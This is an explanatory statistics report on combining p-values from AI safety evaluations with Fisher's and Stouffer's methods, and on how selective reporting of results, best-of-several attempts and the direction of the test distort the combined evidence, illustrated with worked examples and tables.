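# Combining p-values from AI safety evaluations when some results go unreported: Fisher's and Stouffer's methods under publication bias

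## How Fisher's and Stouffer's methods combine p-values

Fisher's method and Stouffer's method each combine the p-values of several independent tests into a single p-value. Ronald Fisher published his method in the 1932 edition of *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. Stouffer's method is named after Samuel Stouffer, who used it with colleagues in a 1949 study of American soldiers. Researchers in genetics, psychology, medicine and physics use both methods for meta-analysis, the pooling of results from separate studies, mostly when they have the p-values but not the underlying data. Both methods assume that no result was left out because of what it showed. Deciding whether to publish a result based on what it shows is called selective reporting, and its effect on the published record is called publication bias.

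AI companies produce collections of this kind when they evaluate a model before release, using sets of prompts or tasks to measure how often it fails in some way or whether it has some dangerous ability. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a simple version, in which a developer runs the system on independent inputs, records whether each output contains a failure, and wants a procedure that certifies when the system is safe to release. Suppose the company publishes several results, each with a p-value, and a regulator or customer wants a single verdict. Fisher's and Stouffer's methods can provide one by combining the p-values, but the reader can apply them only to the results the company chose to publish.

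In an invented example, a company reports three evaluations of one model, with p-values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.02. What should a reader conclude from the three results together?

### A single test

A statistical test measures the evidence against a claim called the null hypothesis. For each of the three reported results, the null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at or above a limit fixed in advance, say 5 per cent of prompts. Rejecting it is evidence that the failure rate is below the limit, so these are tests for safety.

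The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here "extreme" means towards fewer failures, so the test is one-sided. Automated evaluation already uses one-sided tests. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), an AI agent checks hypotheses about how another model behaves, and its instructions prescribe a one-sided test whenever the aim is to show that a rate lies above or below a threshold. Direction matters when combining p-values because a two-sided p-value is small both for a model that fails far less often than the limit and for one that fails far more often. Combining two-sided p-values would therefore treat opposite results as evidence of the same thing.

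A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.001 does not mean that the hypothesis has a one in a thousand chance of being true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts this misreading first in a list of 25 common ones.

The researcher sets a significance level, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. The false rejection rate is how often the test rejects a true null hypothesis. A test is valid if this rate is at or below the significance level, and conservative if the rate is below it.

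Both methods of combination rest on one fact: if the null hypothesis is true and the test statistic is continuous, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The proof is short, and *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) gives it in an appendix. Let T be the test statistic, with small values counting against the null, and let F(t) be the probability under the null that T is at most t. The p-value is then F(T), and for any number u between 0 and 1,

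P(p ≤ u) = P(F(T) ≤ u) = P(T ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u.

The p-value is at most 0.01 exactly when the test statistic T falls in the most extreme 1% of its null distribution, which happens one time in a hundred if the null hypothesis is true. The same holds for every other threshold, so under the null the p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

In evaluations, p-values may not be exactly uniform under the null hypothesis, for two reasons. First, the null hypothesis "at or above 5 per cent" covers many failure rates, and the p-value is uniform only if the true rate is exactly 5 per cent. If the true rate is higher, large p-values become more common, which makes the test conservative but still valid. Second, failure counts are discrete. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a text on validating AI in physics, notes that p-values from discrete data are only approximately uniform and tend to be conservative.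 For now, this report treats the three reported results as idealised continuous tests.

### Fisher's method

The null hypothesis of a combined test, called the global null, is that the null is true in every individual test. For the three reported results, this means that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit on all three evaluations. If the tests are independent and each true rate is exactly at its limit, the three p-values are independent draws from the uniform distribution. Combining them then requires a function of the p-values whose distribution is known.

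Fisher's method uses the product of the p-values. In a passage that Brainder's *The logic of the Fisher method to combine P-values* (2012) reproduces, Fisher explains that he wanted to handle cases where few or none of the tests are significant alone, yet the probabilities seem "on the whole lower than would often have been obtained by chance". The product of the three reported p-values is 0.0000002. The combined p-value is the probability of getting a product this small or smaller if every null hypothesis is true. It is much larger than the product itself, because multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 always gives a result smaller than any of them, so products near zero are common even when every null is true.

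Logarithms supply it. Let p be uniform. For any positive x,

P(−2 ln p ≥ x) = P(p ≤ e^(−x/2)) = e^(−x/2).

A chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom is the distribution of the sum of ν squared, independent standard normal variables (normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1). With two degrees of freedom, the probability that this sum is at least x also comes to e^(−x/2). So minus two times the logarithm of a uniform p-value follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. Adding k independent quantities of this kind amounts to adding 2k squared normals, and therefore

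X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom under the global null. The factor of two has no deep meaning. It puts the sum on a scale for which Fisher's readers had printed tables.

The three reported results contribute 13.82, 9.21 and 7.82, which makes 30.85 on 6 degrees of freedom. Under the global null such a sum averages 6, and it exceeds 12.59 only one time in twenty. With 6 degrees of freedom the tail probability has a simple form,

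P(X ≥ x) = e^(−x/2) × (1 + x/2 + (x/2)²/2).

The first factor is the raw product, 0.0000002. The bracket is about 135, which is the correction missing from the naive reading. Multiplying the two gives a combined p-value of about 0.000027, or roughly one in 37,000.

### Stouffer's method

Stouffer's method starts from z-scores. A z-score re-expresses a p-value as a number of standard deviations on the normal curve: z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. A p-value of 0.5 becomes a z-score of 0, smaller p-values become positive scores, and p-values above 0.5 become negative ones. If p is uniform then so is 1 − p, and

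P(z ≤ t) = P(1 − p ≤ Φ(t)) = Φ(t),

so z follows the standard normal distribution. The sum of k independent standard normal variables is again normal, with mean 0 and variance k. Dividing by the square root of k brings the variance back to 1:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k.

Under the global null, Z is therefore standard normal, and its upper tail gives the combined p-value. The formula's origin is obscure, but *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (Cousins, 2007) traces it to a footnote in the soldiers study. Stouffer and his colleagues wanted to know whether men with a better attitude had a better chance of promotion, so they added three z-scores and divided the sum by √3.

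The company's three results have z-scores of 3.09, 2.33 and 2.05, which sum to 7.47. Dividing by √3 gives 4.31. The combined p-value is about 0.000008, or roughly one in 120,000.

Both methods are exactly valid under their assumptions, so the more than threefold difference between their results does not indicate an error. Yoon, Baik and colleagues (2021) checked the methods' validity by simulation in *Powerful p-value combination methods to detect incomplete association*. They drew sets of 2, 10, 30 and 100 uniform p-values, 100,000 times each, and tested at the 5 per cent level. Fisher's method rejected the null hypothesis in 4.87 to 5.04 per cent of the runs, and Stouffer's in 4.92 to 5.06 per cent.

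### What a rejection means

With either calculation, a reader would reject the global null at any ordinary significance level and conclude that at least one of the three null hypotheses is false, though not necessarily all three.

For safety testing, this conclusion is much weaker than the tiny p-value makes it look. Suppose the three evaluations had produced p-values of 0.00001, 0.5 and 0.5. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of about 0.00024, although on two of the three evaluations the model did no better than a model exactly at the limit. The combined p-value is evidence that the model is better than the limit on at least one evaluation, but not that it is better on all three.

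A combined p-value also does not measure the size of an effect, which here is how far the failure rate lies below the limit. Even a single p-value does not measure this. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent. By the usual normal approximation, a measured failure rate of about 2.9 per cent on 1,000 prompts gives a p-value of 0.001, and so does a rate of 4.8 per cent on 100,000 prompts. The p-values match even though the first rate is about 2.1 percentage points below the limit and the second is only about 0.2 points below it. *Statistical significance and its critics* makes the general point that a p-value is a probability, not a measure in the units of the quantity under test, and that finding how large a discrepancy the data indicate is a separate step.

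Combining p-values can turn many weak results into a very small p-value. Ten evaluations with a p-value of 0.1 each give a Stouffer z of 4.05 and a combined p-value of about 0.000025, close to what Fisher's method gives for the three reported results. This is one reason why most meta-analysts now combine estimates of effect size when they can. Yoon and colleagues still see a use for p-values when effect sizes are unavailable or the results come from different types of experiment. Safety evaluations often differ in type. A refusal rate, a score on a hacking exercise and an expert's grading of a laboratory protocol share no common unit, but p-values can put them on one scale. *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics* likewise notes that Stouffer's method can combine p-values from different test procedures, and that the individual hypotheses need not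 concern the same kind of effect.

### How the methods weigh evidence

The two methods differ in how they weigh one strong result against several middling ones. The combined p-values below are for four sets of three results.

| Individual p-values | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.000027 | 0.000008 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| 0.00001, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.00024 | 0.0069 |
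| 0.001, 0.01, 0.99 | 0.00078 | 0.037 |

As a rule of thumb, which Cousins takes from the psychologists Darlington and Hayes, Stouffer's method gives the smaller p-value when the results are similar, and Fisher's does when they vary widely. The last row replaces the company's third result with a very bad one. Under Stouffer's method, its z-score of −2.33 exactly cancels the second result. Under Fisher's method, its p-value of 0.99 adds almost nothing to the sum and cannot reduce it.

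At the 5 per cent level with three tests, a single p-value of 0.0018 makes Fisher's method reject even if the other two equal 1. Stouffer's method has no such threshold, because another p-value close enough to 1 can make the sum of z-scores arbitrarily low. *When One Size Does Not Fit All* points out this weakness. Stouffer's method rejects more readily than Fisher's when every test has the same p-value. Salahub and Oldford (2023), in *Balancing central and marginal rejection when combining independent significance tests*, call the largest shared p-value that leads to rejection the central rejection level. For three tests, it is about 0.17 under Stouffer's method and 0.12 under Fisher's.

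As the number of tests grows, these levels rise towards 0.5 for Stouffer's method and about 0.37 for Fisher's. The value for Fisher's method is 1/e, the p-value at which −2 ln p equals 2, its average under the null. Young and Kindzierski (2021), in *Standard meta-analysis methods are not robust*, cite Elston's observation that any p-value below 0.37 pushes Fisher's method towards significance. Both methods will therefore reject the null given enough results at p = 0.3, even though none of those results is significant on its own.

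Fisher's and Stouffer's methods are each the most powerful test against some alternative, meaning the test most likely to reject the null at a given significance level when that alternative is true. In *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017) identify these alternatives using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the most powerful test between two fully specified hypotheses rejects the null when the data are sufficiently more probable under the alternative. Under the global null, every p-value has density 1. Suppose that under the alternative each has density a·p^(a−1), with a between 0 and 1, which rises steeply near zero. For k p-values, the ratio of the alternative's density to the null's is then aᵏ times the product of the p-values raised to the power a − 1. This ratio depends on the data only through that product, so Fisher's method is the most powerful.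 If each z-score is instead normal under the alternative, with variance 1 and a mean μ above zero, the ratio is exp(μ·Σz − kμ²/2). This depends on the data only through the sum of the z-scores, so Stouffer's method is the most powerful.

The second case roughly describes several evaluations that have the same number of prompts and in which the model beats the limit by the same margin. If the numbers of prompts differ, Stouffer's method can be extended by multiplying each z-score by a weight, commonly the square root of the sample size, and dividing the total by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the three reported results had come from 100, 400 and 2,500 prompts in that order, the weighted z would be 3.29 instead of 4.31 and the combined p-value would be about 0.0005, because the strongest result would come from the smallest evaluation and get the least weight.

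In real collections of p-values, some null hypotheses are usually false and others true. Yoon and colleagues simulated this by taking two, four or eight p-values from tests with a real effect and adding up to 30 from tests without one. As they added more p-values from tests without an effect, the weighted form of Stouffer's method lost power quickly, while Fisher's method lost comparatively little. Salahub and Oldford compared Fisher's method with a family of related methods on sets of ten p-values. They found it more powerful when a few tests provided strong evidence, and less powerful when most tests provided a little.

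Birnbaum (1954), in *Combining Independent Tests of Significance*, proved that no single method of combining p-values is best against every alternative to the global null. The only general requirement he found was monotonicity. If a method rejects for one set of p-values, it must also reject for any set in which each p-value is as small or smaller. Every method that meets this condition is best against some alternative. The condition is so mild that even Tippett's method, which uses the smallest p-value and adjusts for the number of tests, meets it. Birnbaum concluded that the choice of method should depend on the kinds of tests to be combined.

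Reviewers have disagreed about Stouffer's method, which adds z-scores. A 1978 review in psychology judged it the most serviceable method under the widest range of conditions, while a statistical paper from the same year found it hard to recommend in any circumstance. Cousins reports both verdicts and attributes such contradictions to the different alternatives the reviewers considered. *Karl Pearson's meta-analysis revisited* (2009) notes that Birnbaum and the textbook by Hedges and Olkin treat Fisher's method as a kind of default when nothing is known about the alternative. There is a separate dispute over which method works better with p-values cut off at a reporting threshold. Computing both methods' p-values and keeping the smaller one is invalid because it rejects a true global null more often than the stated level.

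### What both methods assume

The figures of 0.000027 and 0.000008 hold only under three assumptions.

Each p-value must be valid, meaning uniform or conservative under its own null hypothesis. Contador and Wu (2025), in *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values*, warn that p-values from counts are generally not uniform, so the textbook distributions of Fisher's X and Stouffer's Z no longer apply exactly.

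The tests must also be independent. Fisher's method relies on independence when it sums chi-squared variables, and Stouffer's relies on it when it sums variances. Evaluations that share prompts or a grader may not be independent.

Finally, the set of tests must not depend on the results. This assumption is easy to miss because it doesn't appear in the formulas. Greenland and colleagues insist that it is nonetheless part of the definition of a p-value, because a p-value is a probability under every assumption behind its calculation, including the assumption that nobody used the results to decide which analyses to present. A small p-value can therefore result from selective reporting as well as from a false null hypothesis.

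A company meets this condition if it ran three evaluations and published all three, or if it ran twenty and published three it had named before seeing any results. If it ran twenty and published the three with the smallest p-values, the sum of 30.85 is still correct, but it should not be compared with the chi-squared distribution with 6 degrees of freedom.

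## What selective reporting does to the combined p-value

If a company chose which results to publish after seeing them, the right reference distribution for Fisher's sum or Stouffer's Z depends on how it chose. Statisticians describe the choice with a reporting rule, s(p), the probability that the company publishes a result whose p-value is p. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, calls this a selection function and likens it to a biased coin. The researcher sees the p-value, tosses a coin that lands heads with probability s(p), and uses the result only if the coin lands heads. In tests for safety, a small p-value is evidence of safety, so a company that selects will favour small p-values, and s(p) will fall as p rises.

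Under a true null hypothesis the p-value is uniform. The probability that it lands in a short interval of length dp around p, and that the company then publishes it, is therefore s(p) dp. Dividing by the overall probability of publication gives the density of a published null p-value:

f(p) = s(p) / ∫₀¹ s(u) du.

*Sensitivity Analysis for False Discovery Rate Estimation with Published p-Values* (Cao, Yi and Habiger, 2026) uses the same formula for collections that mix true and false nulls. If s(p) is constant, the density is 1, so published p-values are still uniform. A company that published a random third of its results would therefore leave both methods valid, however many results it hid. Selective reporting distorts the combined p-value when s(p) varies with p.

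Under the rule, whether a result is reported does not depend on the other results. Publishing only the three smallest of twenty p-values does not quite follow this rule, because whether each one is published depends on the other nineteen, but it biases the combined p-value in the same direction.

### Publishing only significant results

In the extreme case, the company publishes every result with p at or below 0.05 and hides the rest. When the null is true, a published p-value is then uniform between 0 and 0.05. Sood uses this case to show how ordinary testing fails, because a reader who tests a single published result at the 5 per cent level always rejects the null, even when it is true.

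If only p-values below 0.05 are published, both methods always reject a true global null, however many results are combined. Each published p-value adds more than −2 ln 0.05 = 5.99 to Fisher's sum. The critical value at the 5 per cent level is also 5.99 for one result, but it rises by only 3.5 for the second and by less for each later one, so the sum always exceeds it. Under Stouffer's method, each z-score is above 1.645, so the combined Z is above 1.645 times the square root of the number of results, while the critical value stays at 1.645.

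Suppose a company publishes three such results about a model that is exactly at the limit on every evaluation. The weakest set it could publish, three p-values of 0.05, gives a combined p-value of 0.0063 by Fisher's method and 0.0022 by Stouffer's. Fisher's sum would average 23.97, which corresponds to a combined p-value of about 0.0005.

Cut-offs other than 0.05 also make rejection certain once there are enough results, as long as the cut-off is below about 0.37 for Fisher's method or below 0.5 for Stouffer's.

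### Publishing some of the others

A softer rule is more plausible. Suppose the company publishes every result at or below 0.05, and publishes each of the others with probability w. The published p-values then follow a mixture. With probability π a published null p-value is a draw from between 0 and 0.05 only, and otherwise it is an ordinary uniform draw, where

π = 0.05(1 − w) / (0.05 + 0.95w).

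For w = 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, π is 0.048, 0.167 and 0.310. These extra small p-values are the whole of the bias.

A p-value drawn uniformly from between 0 and 0.05 is 0.05 times a uniform number between 0 and 1, so it contributes 5.99 more to Fisher's sum than that uniform number would. The average contribution per result therefore rises from 2 to 2 + 5.99π, which is 2.29, 3.00 and 3.86 for the three values of w. For Stouffer's method, the average z-score above the cut-off is the normal density at 1.645 divided by 0.05, or 2.06. The average published z-score therefore rises from zero to 2.06π, which is 0.10, 0.34 and 0.64 for the same values of w.

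The table gives the resulting false rejection rates at the 5 per cent level. The rates for Fisher's method with three and ten results are exact, because the sum is a chi-squared variable plus 5.99 times a binomial count. The other rates are approximate. They use a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the statistic, with a small correction for skewness where it matters.

| w | Fisher, 3 results | Stouffer, 3 results | Fisher, 10 results | Stouffer, 10 results | Fisher, 100 results | Stouffer, 100 results |
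|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 9% | 13% | 11% | 40% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 20% | 41% | 32% | 99% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 35% | 74% | 62% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fisher's method deteriorates faster here because the rule adds small p-values, where minus the logarithm grows quickly. Under the null, each contribution to Fisher's sum has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A p-value drawn from below 0.05 contributes 7.99 on average, three standard deviations above the mean. In Stouffer's method, the same p-value has an average z-score of 2.06, about two standard deviations above the mean of zero. With ten results, Fisher's sum averages 20 under the null and the critical value is 31.41. Replacing two average contributions with two from p-values below 0.05 raises the sum to 31.98 on average,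 which is above the critical value. Fisher's method is sensitive to a few strong results, which gives it power when some nulls are false but makes it more vulnerable to this kind of selective reporting.

Under a different reporting rule, Stouffer's method can have the higher false positive rate. Suppose the company instead hides every result in which the model did worse than the limit, so it publishes only when p is at or below 0.5. With ten published results, Fisher's method rejects a true global null 62 per cent of the time and Stouffer's about 94 per cent. Stouffer's method relies on negative z-scores to cancel positive ones, and this rule removes all the negative ones. Fisher's method is affected less because p-values above 0.5 add little to its sum. A reader who does not know the reporting rule therefore cannot tell which method is safer.

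### Why more results make it worse

In the table, every row with w below 1 gets worse from left to right, for a reason that applies beyond these examples. Null z-scores average zero before selection, so the average published z-score equals the covariance of z and s(p) divided by the average of s(p). If the company favours small p-values, z and s(p) both fall as p rises, so their covariance is positive and the published z-scores have an average μ above zero.

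With k published results, Stouffer's Z has mean μ√k. Its spread does not grow with k and the critical value remains 1.645, so the false rejection rate approaches 100 per cent as k increases. The rate reaches one half at about 280 published results for w = 0.5, 23 for w = 0.2 and 7 for w = 0.1. A stricter significance level only delays this. At the 0.001 level with w = 0.1, the rate reaches one half at about 23 results instead of 7. The false rejection rate of Fisher's method also approaches 100 per cent, because the excess in the sum grows in proportion to k while the margin between the null mean and the critical value grows only like √k.

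Selective reporting also biases meta-analyses that combine effect sizes instead of p-values. In his textbook chapter *Bias detection*, the psychologist Daniël Lakens simulates 100 studies in which the true effect is zero. When 5 per cent of the studies are significant by chance, the meta-analysis estimates a standardised effect of −0.002, with a p-value of 0.86. When selective reporting raises that share to 96 per cent, the estimate is 0.27, more than 21 standard errors from zero. The usual test for disagreement between studies detects none in either case, so agreement among published results doesn't show that they were reported without selection.

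*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models readers who use Bayes' rule to revise their belief in a claim after each publication but ignore unpublished results. In this model, each new publication strengthens belief in a false claim, on average, if the chance of publishing a negative result is below a certain fraction of the chance of publishing a positive one. The paper's formulas put that fraction at about 9 per cent for tests at the 5 per cent level that would detect a true effect 80 per cent of the time. Above it, publications weaken belief on average.

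Unselected evidence about a false claim tends to count against it, so selection must be strong enough to outweigh that tendency before it misleads a Bayesian reader. Fisher's and Stouffer's methods have no such threshold when the model is exactly at the limit, because unselected z-scores then average zero and any selection in favour of small p-values raises the average. If the model is worse than the limit, z-scores average below zero before selection, so Stouffer's method can also withstand some selection. At w = 0.1, that average must be about −0.4 on every evaluation to cancel the bias. Under the extreme rule, no average is low enough, because every published z-score is at least 1.645.

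### How strong is selection in practice?

The best evidence about w comes from fields in which outsiders can count the unpublished studies. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive and 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative. This puts w at about 0.13. Another five negative trials were published as positive. No reporting rule captures this distortion, because it changes the result as well as its chance of publication.

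Selective reporting looks worse in psychology. *Bias detection* reports that 96 per cent of 152 standard articles found what their authors had predicted, compared with 44 per cent of 71 Registered Reports. Journals accept Registered Reports before anyone collects the data, so the results cannot affect the decision. If both groups had tested equally promising hypotheses with equally powerful tests, the gap would put w at about 0.03. But researchers may reserve Registered Reports for riskier ideas, in which case selection was milder than this estimate implies.

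Analysts have assumed quite different reporting rules in their calculations. Cao and colleagues describe an analysis of psychology experiments that assumed results with p above 0.052 were published at 0.006 times the rate of results below it. Under that rule, both methods would reject a true global null almost every time with ten published results. Another analysis used three steps, with the full publication rate below 0.025, 0.7 of that rate from 0.025 to 0.05, and 0.1 of it above 0.05. Cao and colleagues point out that a sharp step can be odd. Under the first rule, a result with p = 0.051 is 167 times more likely to be published than one with p = 0.053.

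### Scargle's file drawer

Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, asked how many hidden studies it takes to produce a spurious result. The "file drawer" is where researchers are said to leave their disappointing results. Scargle argued that the fail-safe N, a popular estimate of the number of hidden studies needed to overturn a finding, was misleading.

Scargle defined publication broadly, as a process of fourteen steps that starts with carrying the study through to its planned end, continues through writing and refereeing, and ends when a reviewer finds the paper and includes its data. The study's result can influence the decisions people make at every step. Scargle doubted that anyone could model all this accurately and regarded the reporting rule as unknowable, so he studied how a range of plausible rules behave.

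Scargle's first model is a sharp cut-off, where only significant results are published. Of 1,000 studies of an effect that does not exist, 50 reach significance and are published, and the other 950 are not. The 50 published z-scores average 2.06, and combining them by Stouffer's method gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁸. His second model is the step rule, where results below the cut-off are published with probability w. He also tried smooth rules, which gave consistent results. Scargle concluded that a modest number of unpublished studies can make a spurious effect look significant, and that readers can trust a combination of published studies only if they have reason to believe that essentially none are missing.

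Scargle's formula for the average published z-score in the step model contains an error that affects this conclusion. It divides by the number of significant studies instead of the number of published ones. At w = 0.5 the formula gives 1.03, but the correct value is 0.10. A company at w = 0.5 hides about nine null results for every ten results it publishes, and the table above puts the false rejection rate for ten published results at 11 to 13 per cent. That is more than double the stated level, but far below the near-certain false finding that an average of 1.03 would produce. The rate reaches 62 to 74 per cent at w = 0.1, where the company hides about 59 null results for every ten results it publishes.

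Scargle's conclusion still holds, for a different reason. In his thought experiment, the hidden studies have the same z-scores as the published ones, but with the signs reversed. The two sets cancel exactly, however strong the published results looked, so a file drawer no larger than the published record can be enough to cancel the published evidence. The rule that hides every result worse than the limit is a realistic version of this. It also hides one null result for each one published, yet it raises the false rejection rate for ten results to 62 per cent under Fisher's method and about 94 per cent under Stouffer's. Two file drawers of nearly the same size can therefore distort the combined p-value by very different amounts, depending on which results are in them. If a company disclosed only the number of its unpublished evaluations, readers couldn't tell the two cases apart.

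A later paper, *A Generalized Publication Bias Model* (2008), extends the argument to reporting rules of any shape by approximating them with many small steps. In one of its examples, the lowest 60 per cent of results have a 0.2 chance of publication, the next 30 per cent a 0.4 chance and the top 10 per cent a 0.9 chance. Although this rule has no cutoff at p = 0.05 and hides only two results for each one published, the published null z-scores still average 0.5. Stouffer's method applied to ten of them rejects a true global null nearly half the time.

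### Reporting the best of several attempts

The example so far assumes that the company runs each evaluation once and hides some evaluations entirely. It could instead publish every evaluation but run each one several times, perhaps with different prompts or settings, and report only the best run. The list of evaluations would then look complete even though each result had been selected. The same selection occurs when a developer tests several private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and lists only the best.

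If the company makes m independent attempts and the null hypothesis is true, all m p-values exceed p with probability (1 − p)^m. The smallest of them is therefore at or below p with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If only the smallest p-value from k independent attempts is reported, the corrected p-value is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For example, a reported 0.01 that was the best of five attempts becomes 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.049. If the attempts share prompts and their results are positively correlated, the correction is conservative, meaning it makes the p-value larger than it should be.

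The smallest of m null p-values has a Beta(1, m) distribution, with density m(1 − p)^(m−1). Cao and colleagues study a rule that reports a result with probability proportional to (1 − p)^(η−1), which produces the same density when η = m. Under a true null, then, reporting the better of two attempts distorts the reported p-values just as much as running each test once and publishing it with probability 1 − p. The two practices differ when the null is false. Readers need to know the number of attempts behind each result in the first case and the reporting rule in the second.

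Even one extra attempt per evaluation greatly raises the false positive rate. If a company reports only the lower p-value from two attempts on each of ten evaluations, Fisher's method rejects a true global null about 39 per cent of the time and Stouffer's about 56 per cent. Stouffer's rate is again higher because the lower of two p-values is seldom large.

A reader who knows m can correct each p-value and combine the corrected values as usual. The correction gives the following for the three reported results.

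| Attempts behind each result | Corrected p-values | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.000027 | 0.000008 |
| 2 | 0.002, 0.020, 0.040 | 0.00016 | 0.00006 |
| 5 | 0.005, 0.049, 0.096 | 0.0016 | 0.0007 |
| 20 | 0.020, 0.182, 0.332 | 0.036 | 0.025 |

With twenty attempts behind each of these results, sixty in all, both methods still reject the global null at the 5 per cent level, but Fisher's combined p-value becomes more than a thousand times larger.

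### Genuine and fake p-values

A reader usually does not know which results, if any, were the best of several attempts. *Meta-Analysis of Genuine and Fake p-Values* (2024) addresses this case. It defines a p-value as genuine if it comes from a single attempt, and fake if it is the smaller of two. In its scenario, a researcher gets a p-value above 0.05, repeats the experiment hoping for a smaller one, and does not report the first attempt. The paper assumes two attempts because experiments are costly and a researcher who fails twice will probably give up. That assumption suits laboratory work better than automated evaluations, where another run may cost very little.

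When a collection mixes genuine and fake p-values, Fisher's sum no longer follows a chi-squared distribution, and the exact formulas are too unwieldy to use. Santos, Brilhante and Mendonça (2024), in *Tables with Critical Values for the Meta-Analysis of Genuine and Fake p-Values*, estimated the critical values by simulation. For each combination, they drew 4,999 samples, repeated this 50 times and averaged the results. The tables cover collections of 3 to 26 p-values, with up to about a third of them fake.

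For ten p-values, the 5 per cent critical value for Fisher's sum is 31.41 if all are genuine, and 32.50, 33.62 and 34.74 if one, two or three are fake. Each fake raises the critical value by about 1.1, close to the increase in the sum's average. The smallest of m uniform p-values adds 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) to the sum on average, so a fake, as the smaller of two, adds 3, one more than a genuine p-value.

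A reader needs to know how many of the p-values are fake, though not which ones, to use the tables. Santos and colleagues say that no reliable procedure exists for estimating this number, and suggest trying several values to see whether the conclusion changes. The earlier paper does this for an invented example of 18 p-values with a Fisher sum of 56.91. The test rejects the global null at the 2.5 per cent level if at most two are fake and at the 5 per cent level if at most five are. With six fakes, the sum is below the 5 per cent critical value of 57.49.

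The paper's figures for Stouffer's method in this example are wrong because they come from the wrong tail of the distribution. They show the critical value at the 5 per cent level falling from 1.64 to 0.76 as the number of fakes rises from none to six, as if hidden attempts strengthened the evidence. The critical value should rise to about 2.4. A proposed adjustment to Fisher's method has a similar fault. It replaces −2 ln p with −2m ln(1 − p), which has the right distribution under the null but grows as p grows, so large p-values would count as evidence against the null.

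The model of a fake p-value also understates the effect of the selection the paper describes. In the paper's most realistic scenario, a researcher whose first attempt fails publishes the second only if it is significant. Under a true null, the published p-value is then uniform between 0 and 0.05, because a second attempt above 0.05 never appears. It adds 7.99 to Fisher's sum on average, while the tables assume 3. If three of ten published p-values arose in this way and the other seven were genuine, the correct 5 per cent critical value would be 31.41 plus three times 5.99, or 49.4, compared with 34.74 in the tables.

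## Whether the evaluation tests for danger or for safety

The false rejection rates in the previous section rise because the company prefers to publish small p-values, which are good news in a test for safety. Other evaluations test for danger, starting from the null hypothesis that the model lacks some dangerous capability. There a small p-value is bad news, so a company that hides bad news hides the small p-values. Hiding bad news makes the model look safer than it is in both cases, but it makes a combined test for safety reject too often and a combined test for danger reject too rarely.

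### Two null hypotheses

In a test for safety, a false rejection certifies an unsafe model. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to cap the probability of that error. The opposite error, failing to reject when the model is below the limit, holds back a safe model.

A test for danger raises a false alarm if it rejects the null hypothesis for a safe model. The more serious error is failing to reject it for a dangerous model, which lets that model through. The significance level limits only the probability of a false alarm. The probability of missing a dangerous model depends on the test's power, which depends on how many prompts or participants the company pays for and which results it publishes.

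Suppose a model fails on 29 of 1,000 prompts. A test for safety, whose null is that the failure rate is at least 5 per cent, gives a p-value of about 0.0007. A test for danger, whose null is that the rate is at most 2 per cent, gives about 0.03. The company can correctly report significant evidence of safety and a critic can correctly report significant evidence of danger, because the rate probably lies between 2 and 5 per cent. With 3 failures in 100 prompts, the measured rate is almost the same, but the p-values are 0.26 for safety and 0.32 for danger. A company that ran only this smaller test could truthfully report no significant evidence of danger, although it would have no significant evidence of safety either.

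### Hiding rejections keeps the test valid

If the company hides bad news from tests for danger, the reporting rule s(p) rises with p, or at least never falls. Under the null, the probability that a published p-value is at most t is then

P(p ≤ t | published) = ∫₀ᵗ s(u) du / ∫₀¹ s(u) du ≤ t,

because the average of s between 0 and t cannot exceed its average between 0 and 1. Each published p-value is conservative. Larger p-values can only make Fisher's and Stouffer's methods less likely to reject, so the combined test keeps its false rejection rate at or below the stated level.

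Suppose a company publishes a test for danger only when p exceeds 0.05, and a reader combines two of the published results. At the 5 per cent level, Fisher's method rejects when the product of the two p-values is at most 0.0087. If the global null is true, Fisher's method now rejects about 0.5 per cent of the time and Stouffer's about 1.4 per cent. Rejection is still possible because two results can be significant together when neither is significant alone. For example, two p-values of 0.06 combine to 0.024 under Fisher's method and 0.014 under Stouffer's.

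A stricter company could make rejection impossible by hiding every p-value below 0.5. No published z-score would then be positive, so Stouffer's method could never reject. Fisher's method couldn't either, because each result would add at most 1.39 to its sum, while the critical value is more than 2 per result.

If the p-values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.02 came from tests for danger and the company had hidden only bad news, a reader could accept Fisher's combined p-value of 0.000027 as strong evidence of danger, because leaving out other small p-values could not have made the combined value so small. If they came from tests for safety, they may be only the smallest p-values from a long list of tests.

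### One missing result can hide the danger

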